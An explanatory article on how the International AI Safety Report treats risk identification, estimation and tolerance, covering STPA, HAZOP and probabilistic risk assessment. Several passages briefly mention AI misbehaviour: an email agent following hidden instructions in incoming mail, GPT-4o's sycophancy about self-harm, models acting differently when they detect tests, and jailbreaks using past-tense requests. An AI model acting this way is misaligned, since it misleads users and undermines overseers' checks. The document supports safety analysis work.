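# Risk identification, thresholds and risk tolerance in the International AI Safety Report

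## The International AI Safety Report and its account of risk management

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Governments meeting at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned it in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has chaired it from the start. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how to manage them.

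The International AI Safety Report draws on risk management methods from nuclear power and aviation, industries that have long had to make hazardous systems safe enough to use. In those industries, a public body usually decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas developers of general-purpose AI mostly decide this for themselves.

### Editions and authorship

The Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024 after six months' work, with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 experts and came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. After the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024 but before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which outperformed every previous model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning.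 Bengio added a note warning that the report's risk assessments predated these results.

The same difficulty led to two shorter Key Updates later that year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field, and announced the first update, dated October 2025. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), was about technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

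Searches in early December 2026 found no later edition and no third Key Update. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Readers could easily mistake that report for a new edition or Key Update, but the panel is a separate body with a wider remit that includes human rights, culture and the economy.

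More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

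The panel's membership has changed slightly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. China is listed in all three reports. The United States is not on the 2026 list, although a US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for both earlier reports.

Industry's role has grown since the Interim Report, for which Bengio excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies reviewed the 2025 draft, and by 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own risk practices the report describes. It is therefore important that the writers are free to reject reviewers' comments. Panel members who disagreed with the Interim Report could add a note, but only one did. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the tone was excessively negative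 and feared that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

All three reports give evidence without recommending specific policies. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call their treatment of risk management "descriptive" and place policy recommendations outside its scope. The reports still make some judgements. In the 2025 edition, Bengio called some methods helpful and gave the mild advice that "policymakers should seek more evidence from real-world applications". The reports can state that developers choose their own risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation or a society is willing to accept, but because they avoid policy recommendations, they do not say what that level should be.

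### Hazard, risk and risk management

The International AI Safety Report defines a hazard as an event or activity that has the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The wording differs only slightly between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

Carrying a pan of boiling water across a kitchen is a hazard because the water can scald someone. The risk is small if the kitchen is empty and the floor is dry. If a toddler is underfoot, the hazard is the same but the risk is greater, because the cook is more likely to trip and a burn does more damage to a small child.

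The risk from an AI system depends on how often it makes errors, who uses it and for what, and what checks could catch a wrong answer before it causes harm. A laboratory can measure the error rate, but testing the model alone cannot determine the risk. Suppose a chatbot invents a fact in one answer out of a thousand. A novelist asking it for plot ideas may never notice, and the invention may do no harm. A nurse asking it about a drug dose could harm a patient. The likelihood of that harm depends on whether a pharmacist checks the prescription, and its severity depends on the drug. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report drew this contrast between healthcare and creative writing.

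Identifying risks is manageable for a technology with one use. A spam filter can delete a wanted message, and its makers can measure how often it does. The Interim Report uses the term "risk surface" for all the ways a technology can cause harm through accident or malicious use, and expects that surface to grow as the technology becomes more general. A general-purpose model has an extremely broad risk surface because many different people adapt it to purposes that its developer may not have foreseen.

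Defining risk as a "combination" of probability and severity leaves open how to combine them. Analysts often multiply the two to get an expected harm, which makes a 1% chance of injuring a hundred people equal to the certainty of injuring one. Many people would not regard those prospects as equal, and the definition does not require them to. Severity is also open to dispute. Bengio noted in the Interim Report that people may disagree about how undesirable an outcome is, and that "safe" raises the question of safe for whom. Those disagreements are about values, so better measurement would not remove them.

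The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines risk management as the systematic process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and monitoring risks. In the 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues replaced "monitoring" with "governing", though the 2026 edition has a section on technical safeguards and monitoring.

### The stages of the process

The 2025 International AI Safety Report divides risk management into five connected stages. A hospital that wants to let nurses ask a chatbot about drug doses would go through them roughly as follows.

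1. *Risk identification* is finding, recognising and describing risks. Staff, patients and outside experts work out what could go wrong, and an invented dose is one item on their list.
2. *Risk assessment* is understanding the nature of a risk and determining its level. The hospital estimates how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong, how many of those errors would reach a patient, and what they would do.
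3. *Risk evaluation* is comparing that level with criteria, to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. The hospital needs such criteria before it can take this step; an estimate of harm does not contain its own verdict.
4. *Risk mitigation* is choosing and applying measures that reduce the risk. A pharmacist might check every dose, or the hospital might block questions about the most dangerous drugs.
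5. *Risk governance* connects these decisions to the organisation's strategy and makes particular people answerable for them. Someone owns the risk, keeps the records and reports the accidents.

The 2026 edition divides risk management into four components. Bengio and colleagues combined assessment and evaluation into one component, "risk analysis and evaluation", and drew the process as a repeating cycle. They put governance in the middle because they consider it necessary for the other parts to work. Each round of the cycle can change the next. For example, if a hospital's pharmacists catch far more errors than expected, the hospital has to redo its risk estimate.

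| Task | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Find and describe what could go wrong | Risk identification | Risk identification |
| Work out how likely and how severe it is | Risk assessment | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Compare the result with criteria of acceptability | Risk evaluation | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Choose and apply safeguards | Risk mitigation | Risk mitigation |
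| Assign responsibility, document and report | Risk governance, last of five stages | Risk governance, at the centre of the cycle |

Under the merged 2026 heading, the analyst still both determines a level of risk and compares it with established criteria. But the merger makes an existing confusion over the word "evaluation" more likely. In risk management, the word means judging whether a risk is acceptable. AI researchers use it to mean testing a model, for example by scoring its answers to a fixed list of questions about computer security. Bengio pointed out the double meaning in the 2025 edition. The 2026 scheme lists "model evaluation" as one of the methods under "risk analysis and evaluation", so both senses now appear under one heading.

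The distinction matters in practice because a developer that has "completed its evaluations" has run tests but may not have decided what results would be too dangerous. A reader cannot tell from a table of scores whether it has. Using "model evaluation" for the testing and "risk evaluation" for the judgement keeps the two apart.

### What changed between the full editions

The 2026 report concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include effects on jobs and human autonomy as well as weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after consultation, partly so that the report would complement the broader work of the UN panel. The change does not imply that bias or loss of privacy had become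 less serious, or that the evidence for them had weakened.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The International AI Safety Report listed safety cases as a method of mitigation in 2025, but moved them to analysis and evaluation in the 2026 edition. The definition hardly changed, and the report gave no reason for the move. The 2026 placement has some merit because arguing that a system is safe does not make it safer. The 2025 placement also has some merit, because a developer that has to write a safety case must examine its safeguards and may improve them as a result.

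The simplest explanation for the move is a general re-sorting of methods. It doesn't show that the writers' opinion of safety cases had changed. Other methods moved too, including the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts works towards consensus through rounds of questionnaires. It went from identification to analysis and evaluation. Both editions also present their tables as illustrations and note that the leading standards on risk management use different terms for its parts.

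The treatment of other industries changed more. The 2025 chapter on risk management had a section called "Lessons from other fields", which covered practices from nuclear safety, aviation and biosafety. One of them was ALARP, the rule that risk must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable". The 2026 section on risk management practices has no equivalent discussion and does not mention ALARP. It mentions aviation and nuclear power only briefly, as sectors that use explicit numerical risk thresholds, which AI developers typically do not use.

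The tables also show this shift. In 2025 they had a column for the fields that already used each method, which for safety cases listed defence, aerospace and railways. The 2026 tables give examples from general-purpose AI instead. Their entry for safety cases refers to research on advanced AI and to some developers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out how those developers will test for and manage serious risks as their models improve.

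A likely reason for the change, though the report does not give it, is that there was more AI practice to describe by 2026. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, and the European Union issued a code of practice for general-purpose AI in the same year. The change does not mean that industrial methods had been tried on AI and found inadequate, and some became more prominent. The 2025 report mentioned probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency of accidents by combining the probabilities of the events leading to them, only as a requirement of nuclear regulators. The 2026 report gives it a separate entry in its tables.

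In the Interim Report, Bengio found no well-established risk management or safety engineering practices for general-purpose AI. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a field that had become more structured, but evidence that its methods reduce risk in the real world remained limited. The 2026 edition is the better guide to what AI developers do, while the two earlier reports are better on how nuclear regulators and aircraft makers manage risk.

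## How hazards are identified

A risk has to be identified before anyone can estimate it or decide whether to accept it. Risk identification starts from a description of the system, its expected uses and the people it could harm, and produces a list of hazards specific enough to investigate. Organisations often keep this list in a "risk register". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) recommends that the register also record the assumptions behind the list, the methods used to produce it and every later change, so that an outsider can check the work.

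The description has to cover more than the developer's intended use. A company that sells a chatbot as a writing aid can foresee that some customers will ask it about their symptoms and a few will use it to write scam emails. Some of the people at risk, including those who receive the emails, will never use the chatbot.

### From "hallucination" to a polling place

The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses an example from elections to show how specifically a hazard should be described. "Hallucination", in which a model generates false information, is a broad risk. A narrower version is a model inventing a polling place when a voter asks where to vote in a national election.

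The narrow version is easier to assess because an evaluator can investigate its probability and severity. To estimate the probability, the evaluator can ask the model about several hundred addresses and compare its answers with the electoral authority's list. To judge the severity, the evaluator can ask election officials what happens to voters who turn up at the wrong building and how many would still have time to reach the right one. Nobody can do the same for hallucination in general, because its frequency depends on the question and its severity depends on who believes the answer. The narrow version also suggests a remedy, which is to send voters who ask where to vote to the official website.

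This precision limits coverage. A model that names every polling place correctly may still invent drug doses, and no evaluator can list every possible error in advance. Evaluators therefore need to know which questions people actually ask.

### Ways to fill the list

Many evaluators begin with a risk taxonomy, a list of categories such as malicious use or the leaking of private text from a model's training data. They ask how each category could arise in their own product. This is quick and keeps them from overlooking obvious risks. But the list can look complete when it isn't, a warning that Ziosi and colleagues repeat from earlier work by Koessler and Schuett.

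In threat modelling, the analyst usually starts by deciding who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have, then traces the steps from there to the harm and looks for a weak point at each one. Bengio and colleagues name Meta and Anthropic among the developers that use this method. It is less useful for the invented polling place, because that case has no attacker.

Scenario planning means describing several plausible futures and working out how risks would develop in each. Analysts can extend existing trends to describe the near future, but they have to rely on imagination for the distant future. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has published AI scenarios that range from gradual adoption to global catastrophe. The method can cover harms that have no precedent, but there is no record of such harms to check the scenarios against.

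Domain experts and affected communities can fill some of the gaps. Experts know which errors matter in their field, and communities know how they use a system and what they could lose. Bengio gives the example of crowd audits, in which ordinary users search a product for harms together. Differences in power can make such consultation hard to do well, for instance when a company pays the people whose criticism it has invited.

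Incident databases, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect harms that have already happened. Many rely on voluntary reports and so over-represent harms that attracted public attention, which are not necessarily the most frequent or severe. Public attention can also come late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists first reported it.

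Bug bounties pay outsiders to find and report flaws. Casper and Mindermann describe a similar competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways to bypass the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems in use. Outsiders can evidently find many flaws that developers have missed. But a bounty rewards flaws that someone can demonstrate, so it is unlikely to reveal a harm like emotional dependence, which builds over months of ordinary use.

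### Functional failure analysis and HAZOP

Safety engineers also use procedures that examine a system piece by piece, so that the result depends less on what people happen to think of. The 2025 edition names two, functional failure analysis and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

In functional failure analysis, the analyst lists everything the system is supposed to do and considers how each function could fail. The system might not perform the function, perform it when it shouldn't, or perform it incorrectly. For a car's brakes, that means no braking, sudden braking on a clear motorway, or braking harder on one side than the other.

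HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team writes down what each part of a process should do and then applies a fixed set of guide words to it. If a pipe should carry ten litres of coolant a minute, "more" and "less" lead the team to consider too much coolant and too little, and "other than" leads it to consider the wrong liquid. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, including deviations that nobody has seen.

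The same procedure works on some AI systems. Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI agent access to its sales mailbox. The agent reads incoming mail and drafts replies. Its function is to send each reply to the customer once a salesperson approves it.

- *No*: the reply never goes out, and a customer who reported a dangerous fault hears nothing.
- *More*: the reply goes to everyone on the thread, including a rival firm that the customer had copied in.
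- *Less*: the price goes out without the conditions attached to it.
- *Other than*: the agent sends something else entirely, because an incoming email contained hidden instructions.

HAZOP needs a clear statement of what the system should do, such as "send the approved reply". An instruction like "help whoever writes in" is too vague, because the team has nothing to measure "more" or "less" against. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods were developed for bounded, predictable systems and work less well for general-purpose AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using HAZOP to study AI agents, partly because the method assumes a clear design intent. HAZOP therefore suits a narrow application, such as the sales mailbox, better than the general-purpose model it runs on.

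### STPA and the sales mailbox

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on AI tools for safety engineers, her central insight was that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and poor control rather than a broken part. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists STPA as a method of risk analysis, though it also identifies hazards.

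STPA uses the word "hazard" differently from the report. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives the definition from the method's handbook, which is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. In the kitchen example, carrying the pan is a hazard in the report's sense, but an STPA analyst would be more likely to name boiling water within a toddler's reach.

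For the sales mailbox, the analysis would run as follows.

1. *Losses.* The analyst lists outcomes that the people involved cannot accept. Here, confidential prices reach a competitor, or the manufacturer commits itself to a sale that it did not intend.
2. *Hazards.* The analyst describes states that could lead to those losses. One is that an approved message is waiting to go out after the facts behind it have changed.
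3. *Control structure.* The analyst draws who directs what, and what information comes back. The IT team sets the agent's permissions and sees its logs. The salesperson instructs the agent, reads its drafts and approves them. The agent acts on the mailbox.
4. *Unsafe control actions.* For each instruction or action in the drawing, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe, as in the table below.
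5. *Loss scenarios.* The analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur.

| How the action could be unsafe | The agent sends a reply | The IT team cuts off the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | A customer's report of a dangerous fault gets no answer | Sales and IT each expect the other to act on a leak |
| It happens and causes a hazard | The reply reaches a rival on the thread | Urgent replies sit unsent in the queue |
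| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A quotation goes out after costs have risen | Access ends after the messages have left |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because sending is immediate | Access stays off for weeks, and staff paste customers' emails into their own chatbots |

In the late quotation example, the salesperson approves a price for 500 brackets at 9:00. At 9:04 the steel supplier emails to say that its price has gone up. The agent sends outgoing mail in batches, so the quotation leaves at 9:10, and the customer accepts it. The agent did what the salesperson told it, and the salesperson's decision was sound at the time.

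The hazard in the late quotation is the delay between approval and sending, which the analyst noticed only after drawing the control structure and considering timing. An analyst working from a taxonomy would probably think of leaked data, invented prices and hidden instructions from an attacker, but the quotation contained no private information, was accurate when the salesperson approved it, and involved no attack. The same analyst might still use a taxonomy to identify other hazards, such as the agent copying someone else's copyrighted text into a brochure.

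STPA also turns each hazard into a requirement. Here, the requirement could be that an approval lapses whenever new mail arrives about the same order. The analyst then has to repeat the process, because the new rule can cause new failures. On a busy day, approvals might lapse so often that the salesperson starts clicking "approve" without reading. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the same process in aviation, where engineers might add an automatic warning because pilots are unreliable at checking distances, and then analyse the altered system again.

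### Trials on AI systems

The closest published case to the sales mailbox is a calendar agent that emails people when a meeting changes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) adapts STPA by first listing everyone with a stake in the agent and what they value, then turning each value into a loss. The user values privacy and the other guests value timely news, so the losses include a leak of private information and a late update. Notices must therefore contain only essential details, with nothing private unless the user allows it, and must go promptly to every other guest. The paper counts a meeting's title as an essential detail, but a title such as "Oncology appointment" is also private, a conflict that the written requirement exposes but does not resolve.

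Carlucci and colleagues ran a larger trial. They used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer might use a coding agent on its own software, and they looked for ways in which staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes. They applied three methods to the same case:

- A related method for early designs, STECA, checks a plan for missing responsibilities and feedback. It produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For instance, the published plans name someone who can widen an agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it.
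- STPA began with six losses, eight hazards and three controllers, which were the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. One unsafe control action was that the safety team shuts the agent down too late, either because the warning sat in a queue or because the decision procedure was slow.
- The functional resonance analysis method, FRAM, traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm. It produced four patterns. In one, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code, and so ends up confirming the explanation when the job was to examine the code.

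Carlucci and colleagues have a good case that these methods add something, because tests of the model alone would not reveal a missing manager or a slow procedure. How many of their findings are real is less clear. They had no operational data and did not confirm that any hazard occurs in practice, and a role missing from public documents may exist inside a company. They also accept that other analysts would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They declined to rank the hazards by importance because they lacked the data.

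*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI tools that assist safety analysts, treating the language model, the software that validates its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

The main obstacle to wider use of STPA is the labour it requires. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes it as a process that needs experts and is mainly used where lives are at stake. Mylius cites a more encouraging pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. They judged that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the service's reliability, and the engineers made their estimate with the benefit of hindsight. After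 demonstrating STPA on an AI system, Mylius concluded more modestly that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

Language models could help identify hazards, and Mylius expects a systematic method to make this easier. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to draft loss scenarios and another to group them, but warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider.

### Testing after the model is built

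In conventional safety engineering, engineers do much of their analysis of the causes and consequences of possible accidents before the design is complete, while they can still move a valve or add a second pump. In the 2025 edition of the report, Bengio criticised AI safety for relying mostly on retrospective analysis, in which developers build a model, test it and translate the scores into estimates of risk. He called this a culture of "build-then-test" and warned that it can lead developers to overlook or misjudge serious risks.

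A test can find only the problems its designers thought to look for. Casper and Mindermann report that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which agreed with some users even about self-harm. Three months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had already explained that developers often tune chatbots to win people's approval, and that several popular chatbots sometimes matched their stated views to the user's regardless of the truth. In a prospective analysis, analysts could have started from that fact and asked what would happen when the user was in crisis.

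The criticism still largely holds. Mylius found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann wrote that audits of system and organisational safety were still uncommon in AI.

AI developers have good reason to test late, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it. An aircraft designer, by contrast, chooses the shape of the wing and can calculate much of what it will do. Prospective analysis can't replace tests of a trained model and is better suited to the parts of a system that people design, such as what the model learns to seek approval for, which tools it can use, who must approve its actions and how quickly someone can stop it.

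### Why the list stays incomplete

Even a developer that used all these methods would miss hazards. Some would come from uses nobody planned, as when people who first opened a chatbot for homework help began to depend on it emotionally. Such consequences often appear only after other companies have built the model into their products, where its developer may not see them.

Other hazards would come from later changes. A customer can improve a model's abilities in one field by training it on a small set of extra examples. The manufacturer might let its sales agent issue refunds, so that a misread email directly costs money. Carlucci and colleagues point out that replacing the model can suddenly leave a gap in monitoring, because software set up for the old model may not suit the new one.

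Institutions also change. A company may allow one exception to its access rules, then another, and remove an alarm that has never detected a problem. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but together they leave fewer checks than anyone intended. According to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, some risks may be unpredictable because they result from complex interactions between models, people, organisations and political systems.

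The usual reply is that developers can repeat the identification process. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises them to revisit the main steps, including the search for foreseeable misuse, each time they decide whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment. It also advises them to keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure. This advice is sound and would catch many of the hazards that arise from new tools or models.

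Repeating hazard identification helps less when the developer can no longer act on what it finds. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone may have a copy. If the company identifies a new hazard a year later, it cannot recall every copy. Repetition also does little to reveal blind spots if the same people use the same categories each time. When new information comes from incident reports, someone has usually already been harmed.

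A developer also cannot tell from repeating the search whether it has looked hard enough. Bengio and colleagues caution that failing to find risks does not mean they are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when testers have little access or few resources. Bengio observed in the 2025 edition that nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything, so organisations concentrate on the capabilities most likely to cause harm beyond their risk tolerance. A developer that tolerates more risk can therefore stop searching sooner, and its shorter list of identified risks will make the model look safer.

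## How the probability and severity of harm are estimated

After identifying a hazard, a developer has to estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The nuclear industry does this with probabilistic risk assessment. This method is a useful standard for estimates of AI risk because each step shows what information a full calculation needs.

### Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power

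The analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a failure of the electricity grid. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the plant needs another source of power to run its cooling pumps. An event tree traces what could happen next, splitting at each barrier into one branch where the barrier works and another where it fails.

The probability of each failure comes from a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to its causes. Some causes lead to the failure only in combination (AND), while others are enough on their own (OR). If causes A and B are independent, the formulas are:

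- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

For example, a plant might have two backup generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start (all figures here are made up). The chance that both fail independently is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. But both draw on the same fuel tank, and there is a 0.0006 chance that the fuel is bad, which would stop both. Combining these two chances with the OR formula gives a total chance of almost exactly 0.001 that neither generator starts. An analyst who forgot the shared tank would have estimated less than half of that.

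The grid fails once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. If the generators start, there is still a 0.0002 chance that the cooling pumps fail. If the generators do not start, there is a 0.1 chance that engineers cannot restore grid power before the core overheats. To find the frequency of each path through the tree, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event, f, by the probability of every branch on the path:

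frequency of path = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

| Backup power | What happens next | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.999) | Pumps run (0.9998) | Safe | 0.09988 |
| Works (0.999) | Pumps fail (0.0002) | Core damage | 0.00002 |
| Fails (0.001) | Grid power returns in time (0.9) | Safe | 0.00009 |
| Fails (0.001) | Grid power returns too late (0.1) | Core damage | 0.00001 |

The probabilities of the two paths to core damage add up to 0.00003 a year, or about once in 33,000 years. The analyst repeats this for other initiating events and adds the results. If burst pipes contributed another 0.00002, the total would be 0.00005, or once in 20,000 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a reactor is less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by researchers at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management.

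Severity comes in at the end of each path. Core damage may hurt nobody outside the plant if the containment building holds, so the analyst adds further branches and estimates the consequence, c, of each outcome. The expected harm per year is then:

risk = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

The separate paths are worth keeping because the same total could come from frequent small accidents or one rare disaster.

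### Risk matrices and bowtie diagrams

Many organisations lack the data or time for a full calculation and use simpler tools, such as a risk matrix, which is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The analyst places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score sets the risk's priority. Banks use these grids for credit risk, and Bengio and colleagues found basic versions in some developers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks.

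A matrix hides differences within a cell, which can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, one row might cover yearly probabilities from 0.1% to 1%, the next row 1% to 10%, and a single column losses from $1 million to $10 million. A 0.9% chance of losing $9 million is an expected loss of $81,000 a year. A 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million is an expected loss of only $12,100 a year, but it gets the higher rating. A matrix also gives no way to add risks together. Twenty "low" risks may be worse in total than one "high" risk, and a single cause, like the shared fuel tank, could set off several of them at once.

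The centre of a bowtie diagram shows the moment when control is lost. The left side shows causes and the barriers that should prevent the event, and the right side shows consequences and the barriers that should limit the damage. In effect, the diagram joins a simple fault tree to a simple event tree. For the hospital chatbot that answers nurses' questions about drug doses, the central event might be a wrong dose appearing on the nurse's screen. One cause is outdated drug information, and a barrier against it is a rule that the chatbot must quote the official dosing guide. The pharmacist's check and patient monitoring are barriers on the right.

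A bowtie diagram makes missing barriers easy to see. But it usually has no probabilities, so a weak barrier looks the same as a strong one. It can also hide a shared cause of failure. If the pharmacist checks doses by asking the same chatbot, the check may repeat the original error, yet the diagram still shows it as a separate barrier. An analyst can add numbers to a bowtie, but this requires much the same data as an event tree.

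### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

The 2025 International AI Safety Report found "no fully validated, systematic approaches" to assessing the severity and likelihood of harm from general-purpose AI. Eight months earlier, the Interim Report had described the methods as too undeveloped for good quantitative analysis.

The hospital chatbot shows what is missing. Suppose tests find that it gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. To turn that into a number of injuries, the hospital has to know how many doses nurses ask about, what share of the errors pharmacists miss, and what share of the missed errors cause serious injury:

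100,000 questions × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 serious injury a year

Only the 0.001 comes from testing the model. The hospital could count its questions and study its pharmacists, but the model's developer would have to do this for every organisation that uses the model, including those using it for purposes the developer never expected. Bengio concluded that test results cannot give a reliable risk figure without strong assumptions about how people will use the model, and that such assumptions are hard to justify for a general-purpose technology.

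Even the measured error rate may not hold outside the test. Bengio gives the example of a model that can pass the bar exam but cannot write an effective legal brief. The 2026 edition describes a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

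Some harms are difficult to define. Developers can check a dose against a dosing guide, but they have no equivalent for deciding whether a remark is "toxic" or "biased". They often rely on people to label examples, and labellers from similar backgrounds may all miss the same insult. Collecting more labels from the same people would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

The 2026 edition adds that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, partly because researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Deliberate misuse makes such assurances even harder to give. An engineer can treat a generator's failure to start as a matter of chance and estimate its probability from the records of similar generators. But a chatbot safeguard that fails on only one in a million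 ordinary requests might fail every time for an attacker who has found the right wording. Bengio and colleagues give the example of researchers who got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Several groups have tried to estimate AI risks despite these problems. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, kept the structure of the nuclear method but asked for less precise numbers. The assessor first looks for hazards in what a model can do, what it knows and what it has access to. The next step is to trace paths forwards from those capabilities and backwards from possible harms, much as event trees and fault trees do. The assessor also considers how a harm could grow, for example by accumulating over time or through an attacker's efforts. The probability of each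 harmful scenario is then:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If these were 50%, 1% and 2%, the result would be one in 10,000. The assessor does not have to give such exact figures, because the method uses broad probability bands that span orders of magnitude. It combines these bands with levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level risk matrix. The bands reflect what the assessor knows more accurately than exact figures would, but they bring back the matrix's problem of treating very different risks alike. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the search for paths can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

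### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at SaferAI, developed a six-step method that gives results in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals copy a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

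1. *Choose the scenarios.* The team combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept realistic combinations in which AI seemed likely to help.
2. *Break each scenario into factors.* These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The team divided success into steps, such as breaking in and spreading through the network. The attack fails if any step fails, so the probabilities of the steps multiply.
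3. *Estimate the risk without AI.* Figures came from law enforcement, security companies and news reports, and an expert reviewed them. For the ransomware scenario, 10 criminal groups × 200 attacks × a 6.4% success rate × $0.8 million gives $102 million a year.
4. *Choose indicators of AI ability.* The team used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
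5. *Estimate the effect of AI.* Experts estimated each factor on the assumption that attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task.
6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of results with a probability for each part of it.

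The fifth step, turning a test score into a risk estimate, depends on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that nuclear regulators also use expert judgement. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and task, the participants gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

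This took so much work that the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario and got the following results for annual damage.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
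|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

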